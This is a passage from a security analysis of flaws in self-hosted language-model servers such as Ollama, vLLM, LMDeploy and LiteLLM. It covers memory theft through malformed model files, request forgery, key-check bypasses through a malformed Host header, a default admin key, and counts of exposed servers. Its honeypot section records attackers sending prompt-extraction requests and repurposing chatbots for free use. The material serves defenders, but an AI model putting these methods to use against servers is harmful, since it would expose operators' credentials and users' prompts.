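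Suppose a file declares 100,000 numbers but contains only 1,000, and each number takes up two bytes. The conversion would then read 198,000 bytes that are not part of the file, enough to hold about 30,000 words of English text.

To collect the result, the attacker could use Ollama's push command to send the finished model to a remote registry they control. According to Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), the whole attack takes three requests, none of which needs a credential.

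Ollama is written in Go, a programming language that normally stops a program when it tries to read beyond its data. Go's "unsafe" package gives up this protection for low-level work. According to the full technical report, which the vulnerability database GCVE reproduces in *Bleeding Llama* (2026), Ollama uses this package in only one place, and the bug is there.

Cyera's researchers demonstrated the attack on a server where three people were chatting with Llama 3.1 from their own computers. The stolen data included the users' prompts, the standing instructions given to other models, and the host machine's environment variables, which often contain keys. Cyera adds that when developers connect coding assistants to Ollama, the memory may also hold source code and the output of other programs.

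Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama found old prompts in the memory of local model software, but they assumed the attacker was already running a program on the machine. With Bleeding Llama, an attacker could collect such prompts over a network.

Cyera overstates two points. Its technical report says that an attacker can extract the entire memory of the process, but each read starts where the file's data ends and runs forward, returning whatever happens to be there. An attacker could repeat the attack to collect more, but could not target a particular person's conversation. Cyera also says that Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default, but NVD's *CVE-2026-7482 Detail* says that default installations accept connections only from their own machine, although many people use the documented setting that opens them to other machines.

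All versions before 0.17.1 have the flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-7482* gives it a score of 9.1 under CVSS 3.1, and NVD lists 8.8 under CVSS 4.0. In both ratings, the possible damage is "high" for confidentiality and availability and "none" for integrity. An attacker can read the server's memory and perhaps crash the server, but cannot change its data. A stolen cloud key could allow much more damage elsewhere.

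Another researcher, Jeremy Brown, found what looks like the same weakness with the help of AI. CERT Coordination Center's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) registers it separately as CVE-2026-5757 and warns that an attacker might also write to memory and take over the whole system. However, the three causes it lists (the missing size check, the unsafe memory access and the push command) explain how data gets out but not how an attacker would change anything.

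Bleeding Llama can use ordinary requests only because Ollama lets every client manage models. A proxy that forwarded only chat requests would have blocked it, but not the vLLM video attack, because the video link arrives in a chat request.

### Links into the operator's own network

A media link can do harm even if every decoder works correctly. If the link points to a service on the operator's private network, the server commits server-side request forgery when it fetches the link.

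vLLM's version of the problem is CVE-2025-6242. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-6242* (2025), versions from 0.5.0 up to, but not including, 0.11.0 fetched media without adequate limits on the destination. The advisory considers the flaw especially dangerous in systems such as llm-d, which runs vLLM in containers across a cluster. An attacker could make one vLLM container send false reports about its KV cache to the software that manages the cluster, and so destabilise the whole system.

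Operators can restrict which domains vLLM fetches from, but before version 0.14.1 this restriction could be bypassed. vLLM used one piece of software to check a link's domain and another to make the connection. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24779* (2026) explains that the two interpreted certain links differently, so vLLM could approve one host and then contact another. The bypass mattered most to operators who had followed the developers' advice and set up a list of allowed domains. Both flaws have a score of 7.1.

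An attack on a decoy server shows how someone might use such a flaw. The security company Sysdig ran a vulnerable copy of LMDeploy, an inference engine from Shanghai AI Laboratory that fetched image links without checking whether they led to a private address. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that an attacker found the decoy within 13 hours of the advisory and sent ten requests in eight minutes. The first link pointed to the internal address from which Amazon's cloud issues temporary credentials to its machines. Later links pointed to ports that databases commonly use and to an outside address that would confirm whether the server could connect to the internet.

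It is less clear how much the attacker could have read. Sysdig says that a database port returned an error that revealed it was open, which would let an attacker map a private network. It also warns that a single successful fetch of credentials could compromise a cloud account. But the session on the decoy did not show that credentials, which are text, could be returned through the engine's image loader, which is meant for pictures. Operators can prevent this theft by requiring the newer version of Amazon's credential service, which asks for a token that a simple download cannot obtain.

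The damage depends on what else the server can reach. A link sent to an isolated machine can't reach anything useful, but the engine behind the firm's chatbot may share a network with databases that have no login because only internal machines can connect to them.

### Flaws that need more than an ordinary request

Some flaws let an attacker run code remotely on a server without logging in, but only if the operator loads a malicious model. In vLLM versions from 0.10.1 to before 0.14.0, the server would run Python code included with a model even if the operator had not agreed to trust such code. NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail* (2026) notes that this happens while the server is starting, before it handles any requests.

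CVE-2026-41523 also requires a malicious model, and it affects vLLM versions before 0.22.0 only when Python runs in optimised mode. Python skips "assert" statements in that mode, and vLLM's developers had written a security check as one. NVD says that "any unauthenticated attacker" can exploit the flaw by publishing a model. The attacker needs no credential for the victim's server, but somebody with control of that server must still choose the model.

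This condition offers less protection on services that let customers upload their own models, because a customer can supply the malicious model as part of normal use, as Wiz did on Hugging Face.

Other flaws affect ports that only the operator's own machines should reach. LMCache stores KV caches for engines such as vLLM. In one mode, it runs as a separate server that receives messages from the engines. It unpacks part of each message with pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions, before checking the message's type. Anyone who can reach the port can therefore run code on the server with a single message.

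The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that this flaw, CVE-2026-105192, affects versions 0.3.9 to 0.5.5. The port accepts only local connections unless the operator changes a setting, but the project's own example for Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, changes it. vuln.today's *Lmcache* lists several more flaws in the program's internal interfaces, including one that lets an attacker run scripts without logging in.

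llama.cpp has a similar weakness in an optional component that splits a model across several machines. CVE-2026-137567 lets anyone who can reach that component's port write outside the intended memory, which may crash the server or run a program. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, gives the affected builds as b11450 to b12657. Operators who run llama.cpp on one machine and never start the component are safe from this flaw. The project's documentation already called the component "fragile and insecure" and warned against running it on an open network.

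The LMCache, llama.cpp and vLLM video flaws all have a score of 9.8, which doesn't reflect the difference in who can exploit them. Any visitor to a public chatbot that forwards video links could carry out the video attack, while the other two require access to a port that no client needs.

In LMDeploy, a stranger may be able to reach some internal commands as easily as the chat interface. When an operator splits LMDeploy's work among several machines, the engines connect to each other through commands on its web interface. According to *CVE-2026-76850*, those commands need no credential unless the operator has set keys. An attacker could tell an engine to connect to a hostile machine, and then run code in the engine's process. The flaw affects versions from 0.9.2 up to but not including 0.16.0, and only when the operator has turned on this way of splitting the work. The attacker on Sysdig's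 decoy tried a related command after requesting the server's automatically generated list of routes.

### Which attacks would work against a managed service

A managed service that runs the same engine has the same flaws until the provider fixes them. Commercial products that include the engine can also have them. For example, NVD's record for CVE-2026-41523 lists Red Hat's AI Inference Server, which includes vLLM, as affected. None of these advisories describes a test on a managed service, so we can only infer what a customer could do there.

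The vLLM video flaw would probably have worked on a service that offered a video model and let the engine unpack customers' files. The attacker would have needed an account on most services, but open sign-up makes that easy. A provider could have blocked the attack by converting all videos to a safe format on separate, isolated machines before they reached the engine, though checking the text of the request would not have been enough.

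The embedding flaw would have worked only on services that accept embeddings. A provider that sells plain chat can reject them without most customers noticing. Triton's shared-memory feature should be even easier to withhold, because it is useful mainly to programs on the same machine as the server. Request forgery would work wherever the engine itself fetches links that customers send, and the forged requests would reach the provider's network instead of the customer's.

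Bleeding Llama depends on commands that a service with a fixed list of models does not need to offer. A service that converts models for its customers would need the size check that Ollama lacked. A customer should not be able to reach the flaws on internal ports unless the provider has exposed a port by mistake or the customer has already broken into a machine on the internal network.

The harm an attack can do also depends on whether customers share an engine. If a provider gives each customer a dedicated machine, an attacker who opens an account can take over only the engine they rent, and would have to break out of it to reach other customers. On a shared engine, the same attack immediately reaches memory that holds other customers' prompts.

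The last column of the table assumes an unpatched engine and an attacker who has a customer's key.

| Flaw | Interface | Precondition | Result | Against a managed service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM video, CVE-2026-22778 | Inference | Server runs a model that accepts video | Remote code execution | Yes, if the engine unpacks customers' videos |
| vLLM embeddings, CVE-2025-62164 | Inference | Server accepts embeddings | Crash, possibly remote code execution | Yes, if the service accepts embeddings |
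| Triton chain, including CVE-2025-23319 | Inference and shared-memory feature | Client can reach both, and Triton uses its Python component | Access to private memory, possibly remote code execution | Only if customers can use the shared-memory feature |
| vLLM links, CVE-2025-6242 and CVE-2026-24779 | Inference | Server fetches media links and can reach internal services | Server-side request forgery | Yes, if the engine fetches customers' links |
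| LMDeploy links, CVE-2026-33626 | Inference | Server runs a model that accepts images | Server-side request forgery | Yes, if the engine fetches customers' links |
| Ollama model files, CVE-2026-7482 | Model management | Client can create and push models | Theft of server memory | Only if customers can use those commands |
| vLLM model code, CVE-2026-22807 and CVE-2026-41523 | None; the attack comes with the model | Operator loads a malicious model; the second also needs Python's optimised mode | Remote code execution | Only if customers can supply models |
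| LMCache, CVE-2026-105192 | Internal port | Port is open to other machines | Remote code execution | No, unless the port is exposed |
| llama.cpp, CVE-2026-137567 | Internal port | Optional component is running and reachable | Crash or remote code execution | No, unless the port is exposed |
| LMDeploy connections, CVE-2026-76850 | Internal commands on the web interface | Operator splits work among engines and has set no keys | Remote code execution | Only if the service forwards those commands and the engine has no keys |

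## Whether requiring a key stops these attacks

If Ollama had required a key, a stranger could not have used Bleeding Llama to copy an exposed server's memory, because the server would have refused the first of the attack's three requests. People who want servers to require a login by default have cases like this in mind. A key protects vLLM less, because vLLM checks it for only some of the server's functions. Requiring a key does very little to protect a public chatbot or a service that anyone can join.

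### What a key achieves

People who scan the internet for open ports usually have no key for the servers they find. A server that checks for a key first will reject their requests before it downloads a file or decodes a picture.

A key can also tie requests to an account. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* that the server in a hosted product usually validates the credential, looks up the account, checks its permissions and remaining allowance, runs the model, and records the use against that account. The provider can therefore cap or close one account without affecting others. Okta, which sells login software, reports in *Signing in without actually signing in* that some AI providers detect stolen access and automatically log the affected users out and remove their payment cards. But a key also gives attackers something new to steal.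 Okta mentions an AI-testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits through one stolen key.

Accounts also help with slower investigations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations, including hacking and fraud, that the company disrupted on its own service between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them misused the model's answers and did not attack the servers, but connecting their requests would presumably have been much harder without accounts.

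If a small firm gives its whole staff one key, the key shuts out strangers, but it does not show which employee sent a request. Replacing the key locks everyone out until they have the new one.

### Functions that vLLM's key does not cover

Each function of a web server has a path, the part of the address after the server's name. Chat requests to vLLM normally go to a path that begins with /v1. vLLM checks the key on these paths and a few similar groups, but not on any others.

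One vLLM path that requires no key exists for compatibility with SageMaker, Amazon's service for running models. The vLLM developers call it "particularly concerning" because it leads to the same inference functions as the protected paths. A stranger could presumably use it to send a question about a photo, and the server would download the photo, decode it and answer. This counts as an ordinary request because the path is documented and serves normal clients.

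Other open paths control the server. Depending on the operator's setup, they can pause the engine, cancel requests in progress or update the model's weights. Normal clients have no reason to call these paths, so they are closer to the management commands in Ollama. A stranger who can reach the port can use them to stop the service for everybody without sending a prompt.

Operators can add unprotected entry points without noticing. vLLM's optional second interface has no login and listens at the same network address as the main server, so if the main server is exposed to the internet, the second interface is too, unless a firewall blocks its port. Plugins can also add paths, which the key protects only if they fall within the covered groups.

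The developers document all this, so they don't treat it as a newly discovered flaw. huntr's *vllm-project / vllm*, a page on a platform that pays people for reporting flaws, lists several reports from March 2026 about control functions that need no login. The platform marks them as duplicates or "not applicable". But the guide lists one path as protected by the key and later names the same path as a way around it. Operators will probably lose track of what the key covers, as the developers seem to have done.

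The reverse proxy that the developers recommend would block the open paths.

### A check that read the wrong path

The key could also fail on the paths it was meant to protect. CVE-2026-48746 let an attacker use vLLM's protected functions without the key, because two parts of the server read different paths from the same request.

A web request has its path on the first line and the website's name in a separate header called Host. Starlette, a Python framework that vLLM uses to handle web requests, joined the header and the path into a full address, then extracted the path from that address. It did not check that the header contained only a valid host name, so a client could send a malformed header that made the extracted path differ from the real one.

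vLLM's key check used the reconstructed path. The router, which decides which function handles a request, used the real one. The check could therefore pass a request as one that needed no key, and the router would deliver it to a protected function.

The German security company X41 D-Sec found the problem on January 27, 2026, while auditing other code. Its paper *Request Host Header not Validated in Starlette* (2026) reports that automated analysis found several popular open-source projects whose security checks relied on the reconstructed address. In some of them, this allowed remote code execution.

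For vLLM, the direct consequence was smaller. According to the project's advisory, reproduced in vuln.today's *vLLM CVE-2026-48746* (2026), attackers could use the interface without the key. The advisory lists versions from 0.3.0 up to, but not including, 0.22.0, and the project scored the flaw at 9.1. Servers behind nginx or another proxy that follows the web standards were not affected, because these proxies reject the malformed header.

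The bypass affects every vLLM release that has the video flaw CVE-2026-22778 or the embedding flaw, and this matters more than its score. An attacker could have combined the bypass with either flaw to attack a server even if its operator had set a long, random key. Operators who put off an update because they have set a key are relying on a check that is broken in the version they are still running.

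Version 0.22.0 fixed the check by reading the real path. The SageMaker-compatible path still needs no key, so a stranger who can reach an updated server directly can use the model for free through that path.

### Gateways and their keys

Some firms handle logins through a gateway, a program between their applications and the models. LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, accepts requests in one format, forwards them to any of more than 100 model providers, and keeps the providers' keys so that applications don't have to. It can also enforce budgets and record who used what. The developers of vLLM and Ollama expect this kind of separate layer to handle security.

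A gateway that requires a key can still be vulnerable if it is poorly configured. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports on a scan of 3,074 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet. Of these, 294 (9.6%) accepted the example administrator key from LiteLLM's setup guide.

The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) separates the two mistakes combined in that figure. On 191 of the gateways, the operator had set no key, so the gateway would have accepted anything. The other 103, about one in thirty of the gateways in the scan, had a login that anyone who had read the setup guide could pass.

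Wiz ran the scan in February 2026 and published it in September. A second scan in August found more than 85,000 gateways, but Wiz believes most were test systems or honeypots (decoys meant to attract attackers). It is therefore unclear whether the share has changed. LiteLLM's security policy excludes attacks that depend on a missing key, much as Anyscale did with Ray.

An administrator of a LiteLLM gateway can read every provider key stored on it. In Wiz's tests, an administrator could also obtain the machine's cloud credentials. CVE-2026-59821 let an administrator run code as root inside the gateway's container. LiteLLM's developers scored its severity at 2.1 out of 10 because an attacker would first need a highly privileged account. That score understates the risk on the 294 gateways in the scan, where a default key gave everyone that level of access.

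Changing the key takes a minute and requires no update, but attackers could exploit several flaws in LiteLLM even if the operator had chosen a strong key.

In CVE-2026-59822, the LiteLLM gateway accepted any text as a credential. LiteLLM can connect models to outside tools, such as databases and code repositories, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its MCP interface accepted both LiteLLM's own keys and tokens that users had obtained from an outside service such as GitHub. If a credential failed the check for LiteLLM keys, the code treated it as a token for the outside service and let the request continue with an empty identity, without checking at that point whether the token was real. According to Shriki, the flaw worked on hundreds of public gateways, and what an attacker could do next depended on which tools the operator had made available to all users. Bitsight's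 *CVE-2026-59822 Details* gives 1.84.0 as the first fixed version.

CVE-2026-42271 let LiteLLM users run commands on the gateway, but only if they had a valid credential. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* explains that an attacker could take over the gateway without a credential by combining this flaw with the Starlette flaw that let strangers use vLLM for free. On September 2, 2026, CISA added the Starlette flaw and CVE-2026-59822 to its list of flaws known to be exploited, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure*.

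A valid key with few privileges could also be enough for an attack. The security company Check Point found that LiteLLM versions before 1.83.9 did not check permissions on a function that changes the gateway's configuration. In *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, Palmer (2026) quotes Check Point's head of AI agent security research as saying that anyone with an account could take over the gateway.

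New flaws keep appearing in gateways. OffSeq's *Threat Radar* entry for CVE-2026-145672 (2026), published on December 6, describes one that lets a stranger read files from the gateway. A gateway can still be worth using, but a firm that installs one to protect its engine adds a program that attackers can reach without logging in and that stores more valuable secrets than the engine does.

### Applications that use their key for strangers

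Strangers can reach the model server through the firm's public chatbot even when the key check works correctly, because the chatbot sends its own valid key with every visitor's message.

People already exploit this arrangement to get free answers. Vercel's *Protecting against token theft* describes Chipotlai Max, a coding assistant that comes with an adapter for Chipotle's customer-service chatbot. The adapter turns the chatbot into a general-purpose model interface, so the restaurant chain pays for other people's programming help. Chipotlai Max's developers asked for volunteers to do the same with the chatbots of Home Depot, Target and other chains.

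Vercel, which hosts websites, points out that the adapter can have its own login, with users logging in to the adapter and never to the restaurant's site. The site therefore has to examine each call that the adapter forwards, not just check visitors at the start of a session.

Chipotle said a widely shared example of its chatbot being misused was fake, according to the trade magazine CIO. But the magazine used a similar trick to get Amazon's shopping assistant to write code.

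These people wanted free answers and did not attack the servers. Still, their success shows that a chatbot may forward requests unrelated to its purpose. If the chatbot accepts files or links, a hostile file such as the one in the vLLM video attack could reach the server the same way.

The firm also has trouble using the key to respond to an attack through the chatbot. All visitors share the key, and only the chatbot can distinguish between them, so limiting the key slows everyone down and revoking it takes the chatbot offline.

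### What an account costs on a managed service

On a managed service with open sign-up, an attacker can get a key by registering. How well the key protects the service therefore depends on how easily people can get accounts, and most of the evidence on this comes from people who want free answers.

The November 2026 study by Hou and colleagues covers software that turns the free access offered by products such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek into an interface for other programs. The researchers identified 76 projects by hand, then searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for more. With the help of an AI coding tool, they traced the paths that requests take through the source code, from when a request reaches the project's interface to when the product's answer comes back. They found 513 projects and 1,588 such paths, which drew on 64 services. Manual review confirmed 507 of the 510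 projects selected by the search.

On 304 paths, or 19.1%, the software selects or rotates accounts. In one project, the software goes through a list of accounts, skips any that have used up their allowance for the requested model, and sends the request through the first that still has some. The service applies its limit correctly to each account, but the person who controls the accounts can use many times that limit in total. Another project needs no account because it uses the free access ChatGPT gives visitors who haven't signed in.

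The study measures misuse of free access, not attacks on servers. It leaves out attacks meant only to exhaust a service, as well as developer interfaces, which firms would normally use to buy answers from a managed service. The 19.1% is a share of paths in published code, not a measure of how many people rotate accounts, how many accounts they have or how often providers catch them. Rotation also achieves nothing for someone with only one account. Most of the projects have few followers. Half have at most one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, and the ten most popular have 89% of all the projects' stars.

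With those caveats, the study shows that programmers have made switching accounts routine enough that a user needs no special skill to do it. A limit on each account therefore does not reliably restrict a person. Providers' rules have not prevented this either, although 58 of the 62 services with available terms explicitly prohibit at least one of the practices involved.

Fraud investigators have evidence about the developer interfaces that the study omits. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a service called Poison Claude, which resold access to Anthropic's models and paid for it with sign-up bonuses. One such bonus was the $100 in credit that Amazon gave to new accounts on its model platform, Bedrock. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports that a configuration error revealed nearly 900 active users of Poison Claude, and that such schemes use bots to automate fake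 registrations. According to Hou and colleagues, the payment company Stripe suspected multiple-account abuse in 7.4% of the sign-ups it analysed at AI companies.

Resellers have a harder task than an attacker who wants to break into a server, because they need a steady supply of answers. They have to keep replacing accounts, and their traffic gives the provider a pattern to look for. An attacker with a hostile video needs only one account for a few minutes, so closing it the next day may be too late. Rate limits help little against an attack that takes three requests or fewer.

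Registration may still deter people who would have to use their own name, though probably not those who buy accounts in bulk.

### Whom a key keeps out of each deployment

On the small firm's public vLLM server, requiring a key blocks strangers who try only the standard chat path, but not those who have read the list of paths that don't need one. Before version 0.22.0, anyone who knew how could also bypass the key check. If the firm adds a proxy that forwards only the standard paths and rejects malformed headers, the key blocks nearly every outsider. Staff and anyone who has stolen the key can still send harmful requests.

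When the engine is on the internal network behind the chatbot, requiring a key blocks other machines on that network from the functions the key covers. This helps if an attacker has taken over an employee's laptop or uses a browser to reach internal services, as in the attack on Ray. The key doesn't block any of the chatbot's visitors, because that would take a separate login for the chatbot, which a shop may not want to require of people asking about opening hours.

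Requiring a key is most effective when a managed service runs the model on machines dedicated to one firm, because attackers can't reach those machines by opening their own accounts. If the service's front end checks keys properly, only people who have obtained one of the firm's keys or who use the firm's public applications can still attack.

On shared machines, requiring a key keeps out only people who can't or won't register. The provider can limit or close an attacker's account once it notices something wrong. Until then, the firm's protection depends on the engine having no flaw that a paying customer can exploit.

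## How many servers are reachable, and what attackers do to them

A missing key does harm only if somebody finds the server. Ollama servers are easy to find because they normally use the same port and identify themselves to anyone who connects. Researchers therefore know more about them than about any other exposed engine, but published counts of exposed Ollama servers still range from under 8,000 to about 300,000. More consistent evidence shows that attackers constantly probe open servers and have left traces on many of them.

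### Why the counts differ

*Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026) takes its count of reachable servers from FOFA, a search engine that indexes machines connected to the internet. Elzer and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues searched Shodan, a similar index. Elzer and colleagues also cite a year-long study by Xu and colleagues. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* draws on nearly ten months of repeated scans with Censys, a company that maps the internet. LeakIX and the security company Rapid7 ran their own scans, and *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports Rapid7's results. Cyera, which named the Bleeding Llama flaw, published an estimate.

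| Source | Number | What it covers | Date or period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 320,102 | Services from 15 programs, including 155,423 Ollama entries | FOFA's index on 20 April 2025 |
| Cyera | About 300,000 | Exposed Ollama servers | Estimate, 2026 |
| SentinelLABS | 175,108 | Ollama servers | Accumulated over 293 days |
| Xu and colleagues | 152,137 | Ollama servers | Accumulated over 362 days |
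| Ibrahim and colleagues | 32,723 | Ollama servers | Shodan on 4 July 2026 |
| Elzer and colleagues | Nearly 20,000 | Ollama servers | Shodan, 2026 |
| LeakIX | 12,269 | Ollama servers without a login | February 2026 |
| Rapid7 | 7,675 | Open Ollama servers | 10 November 2026 |

The inference engines Ollama, vLLM and llama.cpp together account for 165,734 of the 320,102 entries, or 52%. The total also includes other kinds of software, such as 24,531 copies of Jupyter Notebook, a tool for writing and running Python, and 15,219 of ComfyUI, which people use mainly to make images.

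Counting index entries can also overstate the number of machines. Of the 4,234 llama.cpp entries, 967 belong to a single domain name that leads to only two network addresses. Only 32,355 of the Ollama entries used Ollama's standard port, and the ten ports most common in the study accounted for fewer than 44,000. The other 111,000 were on ports that few people would pick for a model server, so some may be decoys or devices that give the same reply on every port.

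SentinelLABS and Xu et al. counted every server they saw over many months, including those no longer there at the end. SentinelLABS saw 36% of its servers only once. More than half were on telecom networks, including those of home internet providers, which may change a customer's address from time to time, so one computer can be counted more than once. About 23,000 servers stayed reachable and produced most of the observations.

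Even searches of the same index can return different counts. Ibrahim et al. and Elzer et al. ran nearly identical Shodan queries in 2026, but one count was more than 1.5 times the other. Servers may have gone offline between the two searches, or Shodan may have dropped old entries.

Cyera's estimate is probably too high for the number of servers reachable at once, because it is about nine times the July snapshot and exceeds both totals that researchers accumulated over most of a year. The Shodan searches and SentinelLABS's stable core agree fairly well, and they suggest that between 20,000 and 35,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet at any one time in 2025 and 2026.

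### Reachable, unprotected and vulnerable

A server is reachable if it accepts connections from the internet, and unprotected if it also carries out a stranger's requests without asking for a credential. It is vulnerable if it has a particular flaw that the stranger could exploit. A server can be vulnerable without being unprotected. For example, vLLM had a flaw that let strangers bypass its key check.

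Hou and colleagues sent documented requests without a credential to the Ollama entries to test how many were unprotected. In a sample of 877, they got replies from 309. More than half of those replies were generic text with no information. Excluding those left 134, or about 15% of the sample. They then tested all 155,423 entries and got replies from 22,831, again about 15%.

*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same study, reported that 80% of Ollama servers replied. Both versions report 309 replies, but from 384 servers in the preprint and from 877 in the published paper. The published figures give a share of about 35%, so quoting the 80% overstates it more than twofold.

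Most of the servers that replied in the full test disclosed little. About 22,500 gave their version number and 7,001 listed their models, but only about 300 responded to a request to generate text. The researchers sent only harmless, read-only requests, so the last figure probably understates what a determined attacker could do.

Only 19 of the 6,077 entries were vLLM servers that replied. The search looked for vLLM's name in the title of a web page, so it may have missed servers that show no such page. If the count is roughly right, the servers with the worst flaws are mostly not the ones open to strangers. The video attack that takes over a server works on vLLM, but most of the servers that strangers can use freely run Ollama.

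Counting vulnerable servers is harder still, because a scanner has to identify each server's version and settings and, for the video flaw, the model it runs. The count can also change when someone discovers a flaw, even if the servers stay the same. Every Ollama server online in April 2025 had the Bleeding Llama flaw, because no fixed version existed yet, but probably almost no one knew.

More than 48% of the servers SentinelLABS observed advertised "tool calling", which means that the model can request to run a program or read a file. SentinelLABS considers an open server of this kind the most severe risk it found. However, the label doesn't show that an attacker can run programs or read files, because it describes only what the model can request. In Ollama, a separate program normally has to carry out the request, and a stranger who connects directly to Ollama's port reaches the model but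 not necessarily that program.

### What four decoys recorded

Scans count reachable servers but don't show what visitors do to them, so Elzer and colleagues set up four honeypots that imitated Ollama's interface without running a language model. Two were in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and two were on a university network. At each site, one decoy gave fixed answers and the other kept a record of a visitor's earlier requests, so that a model the visitor had "downloaded" would appear in its list of models. The decoys that kept records could also do simple sums and repeat a phrase on request. The researchers added realistic delays, including almost a minute for loading a new model into memory.

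The decoys ran for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026, and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 network addresses. Most of the interactions (79.36%) were requests for information about the server, such as which models it had or which version it was running. Another 56,063 (19.3%) were requests for model output. The remaining 3,983 (1.4%) were attempts to manage models, and all but 151 of these were attempts to download one.

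Many of the requests for output were also tests. Nearly 32,000 prompts were arithmetic problems, such as 7 times 8, and thousands more asked the model to repeat a number or reverse a string of letters. The senders were probably checking for a working model before doing anything else. Only 19 prompts asked for plainly harmful content, such as a recipe for methamphetamine.

A small share of the traffic consisted of recognisable attacks:

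- **Reading files.** In 55 download requests, the sender gave a file path in place of a model's name. The paths led to cloud credentials, private login keys and the machine's password file, among other things.
- **Server-side request forgery.** Ten requests pointed to internal addresses. Some of these could have revealed a cloud machine's temporary credentials, which the attacker on Sysdig's LMDeploy decoy also wanted. Another 31 pointed to outside addresses, most of which would have told the sender that the server had connected.
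- **Running programs.** Some requests to create a model contained scripts for mining cryptocurrency.
- **Tampering with models.** Senders tried 29 times to give a new model the name of an official one. In 27 other requests, they added instructions that would make a model ask its users for a bitcoin donation.
- **Wasting resources.** Some senders flooded the server with input or asked for answers that would never end.
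- **Extracting text.** In 138 prompts, the sender asked for whatever came before the prompt, in the hope of seeing someone else's conversation or the model's instructions. Others asked for host names, passwords and the names of company projects.

One visitor, using a Russian internet provider, tried several of these attacks in a single run. The model names in its requests contained CVE numbers, some of which were unrelated to Ollama or did not exist.

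Decoys record attempts, many of which would have failed on a real server. For example, attackers put mining scripts into a model's configuration, which Ollama reads as settings and would probably not have run as a program. The decoys also could not show what attackers do after breaking in, because there was no real system to break into.

The number of addresses is a better guide to how many attackers there are than the total number of interactions. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of everything the four decoys recorded, while the typical address sent two or three. Some visitors were research scanners such as Shodan and Censys, which list open servers without attacking them. More than a third of the addresses (1,013) went beyond listing the server and asked Ollama to generate text, but only 45 tried to download a model and only 16 tried to create one.

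Another set of decoys attracted similar traffic. HIVE-AI, a project by Yáñez and Tobón cited by Elzer and colleagues, imitated five kinds of model interface at one site and recorded 16,682 attack requests in 20 days. That is about 830 a day, compared with an average of about 870 a day for each of the Ollama decoys. The two projects differ in what they count, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that an open model interface is likely to receive hundreds of uninvited requests a day.

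### Stealing computing time

Many of these visitors seem to want to use models for free. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, ran its own decoys from October 2025 to January 2026. Its report *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* describes a campaign that began on 28 December and opened 80,469 sessions from two IP addresses in eleven days, trying more than 73 model interfaces. GreyNoise concluded that the attackers were looking for misconfigured proxies that would let them use commercial models at the owner's expense. The LiteLLM gateways that accepted an example key would have been ideal targets.

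GreyNoise also recorded a second campaign, whose senders tried to make servers contact outside addresses that they were monitoring. It came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, and 99% of the attacks had the same technical fingerprint, so the senders were probably all using the same tool. Security researchers routinely test for request forgery this way, and GreyNoise judged that the senders were probably researchers or bug bounty hunters, who may have meant to report any flaws they found.

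On an ordinary open server, a thief uses the owner's hardware and electricity. SentinelLABS identified about 5,000 servers that ran capable models and were online 87% of the time on average, which makes them dependable enough for sending spam or phishing messages in bulk. Thieves may not need to scan for open servers, because some public websites collect the addresses of open Ollama servers, according to Hou and colleagues.

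The bill can be larger if the owner has signed in to Ollama's hosted service and a stranger uses that account. Visitors to the decoys named one of the hosted models in 9,621 requests for output, evidently hoping to use such an account. Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* also mentions possible abuse of cloud credits in connection with Rapid7's scan.

Some people sell access that they have not paid for. Poison Claude, the reseller that Okta investigated, relied on sign-up bonuses and did not need to break into anyone's server. Resellers may use open servers too. On the Ollama decoys, Elzer and colleagues found 172 instructions telling the model to pretend to be a particular, more capable one. A reseller passing off a small model as an expensive one would have a reason to send such instructions, but the instructions alone do not prove a motive.

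### Traces on live servers

When a stranger downloads or creates a model on an open Ollama server, the model appears in a list that anyone can read. On 10 November 2026, Rapid7 read these lists on 7,675 open servers that belong to real people and, according to Cornelißen, found signs of outsiders on 4,209 of them (54.8%).

On 3,091 servers, a model's name looked like a marker left by an automated tool, sometimes containing the server's own network address. On 1,817, somebody had loaded a model from a bare network address instead of a normal registry. Both counts come from the same 4,209 servers, so at least 699 servers had both signs.

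This is stronger evidence than the decoys provide, because the commands worked. Such a marker most likely means that somebody tested whether the server would accept changes and recorded that it did. It is not evidence that the visitor stole data or ran a program. Rapid7 also had to infer from a model's name who had created it, and owners sometimes choose strange names. Its method would also miss the most common kind of theft, because someone who only uses the models already on a server adds nothing to the list.

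Some of the 7,675 servers may be decoys, which attract this sort of visitor. The other counts may also include decoys. For example, the four that Elzer and colleagues built were online on 4 July 2026, so they could be among the 32,723 servers that Ibrahim and colleagues found on Shodan that day.

Despite these doubts, the result suggests that strangers will normally interfere with an Ollama server that anyone can reach and use, so a small firm that leaves such a port open should expect it. The result is of little use for estimating the chance of a full takeover, and it doesn't cover firms that keep their engine on a private network.

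### Confirmed attacks and the time they take

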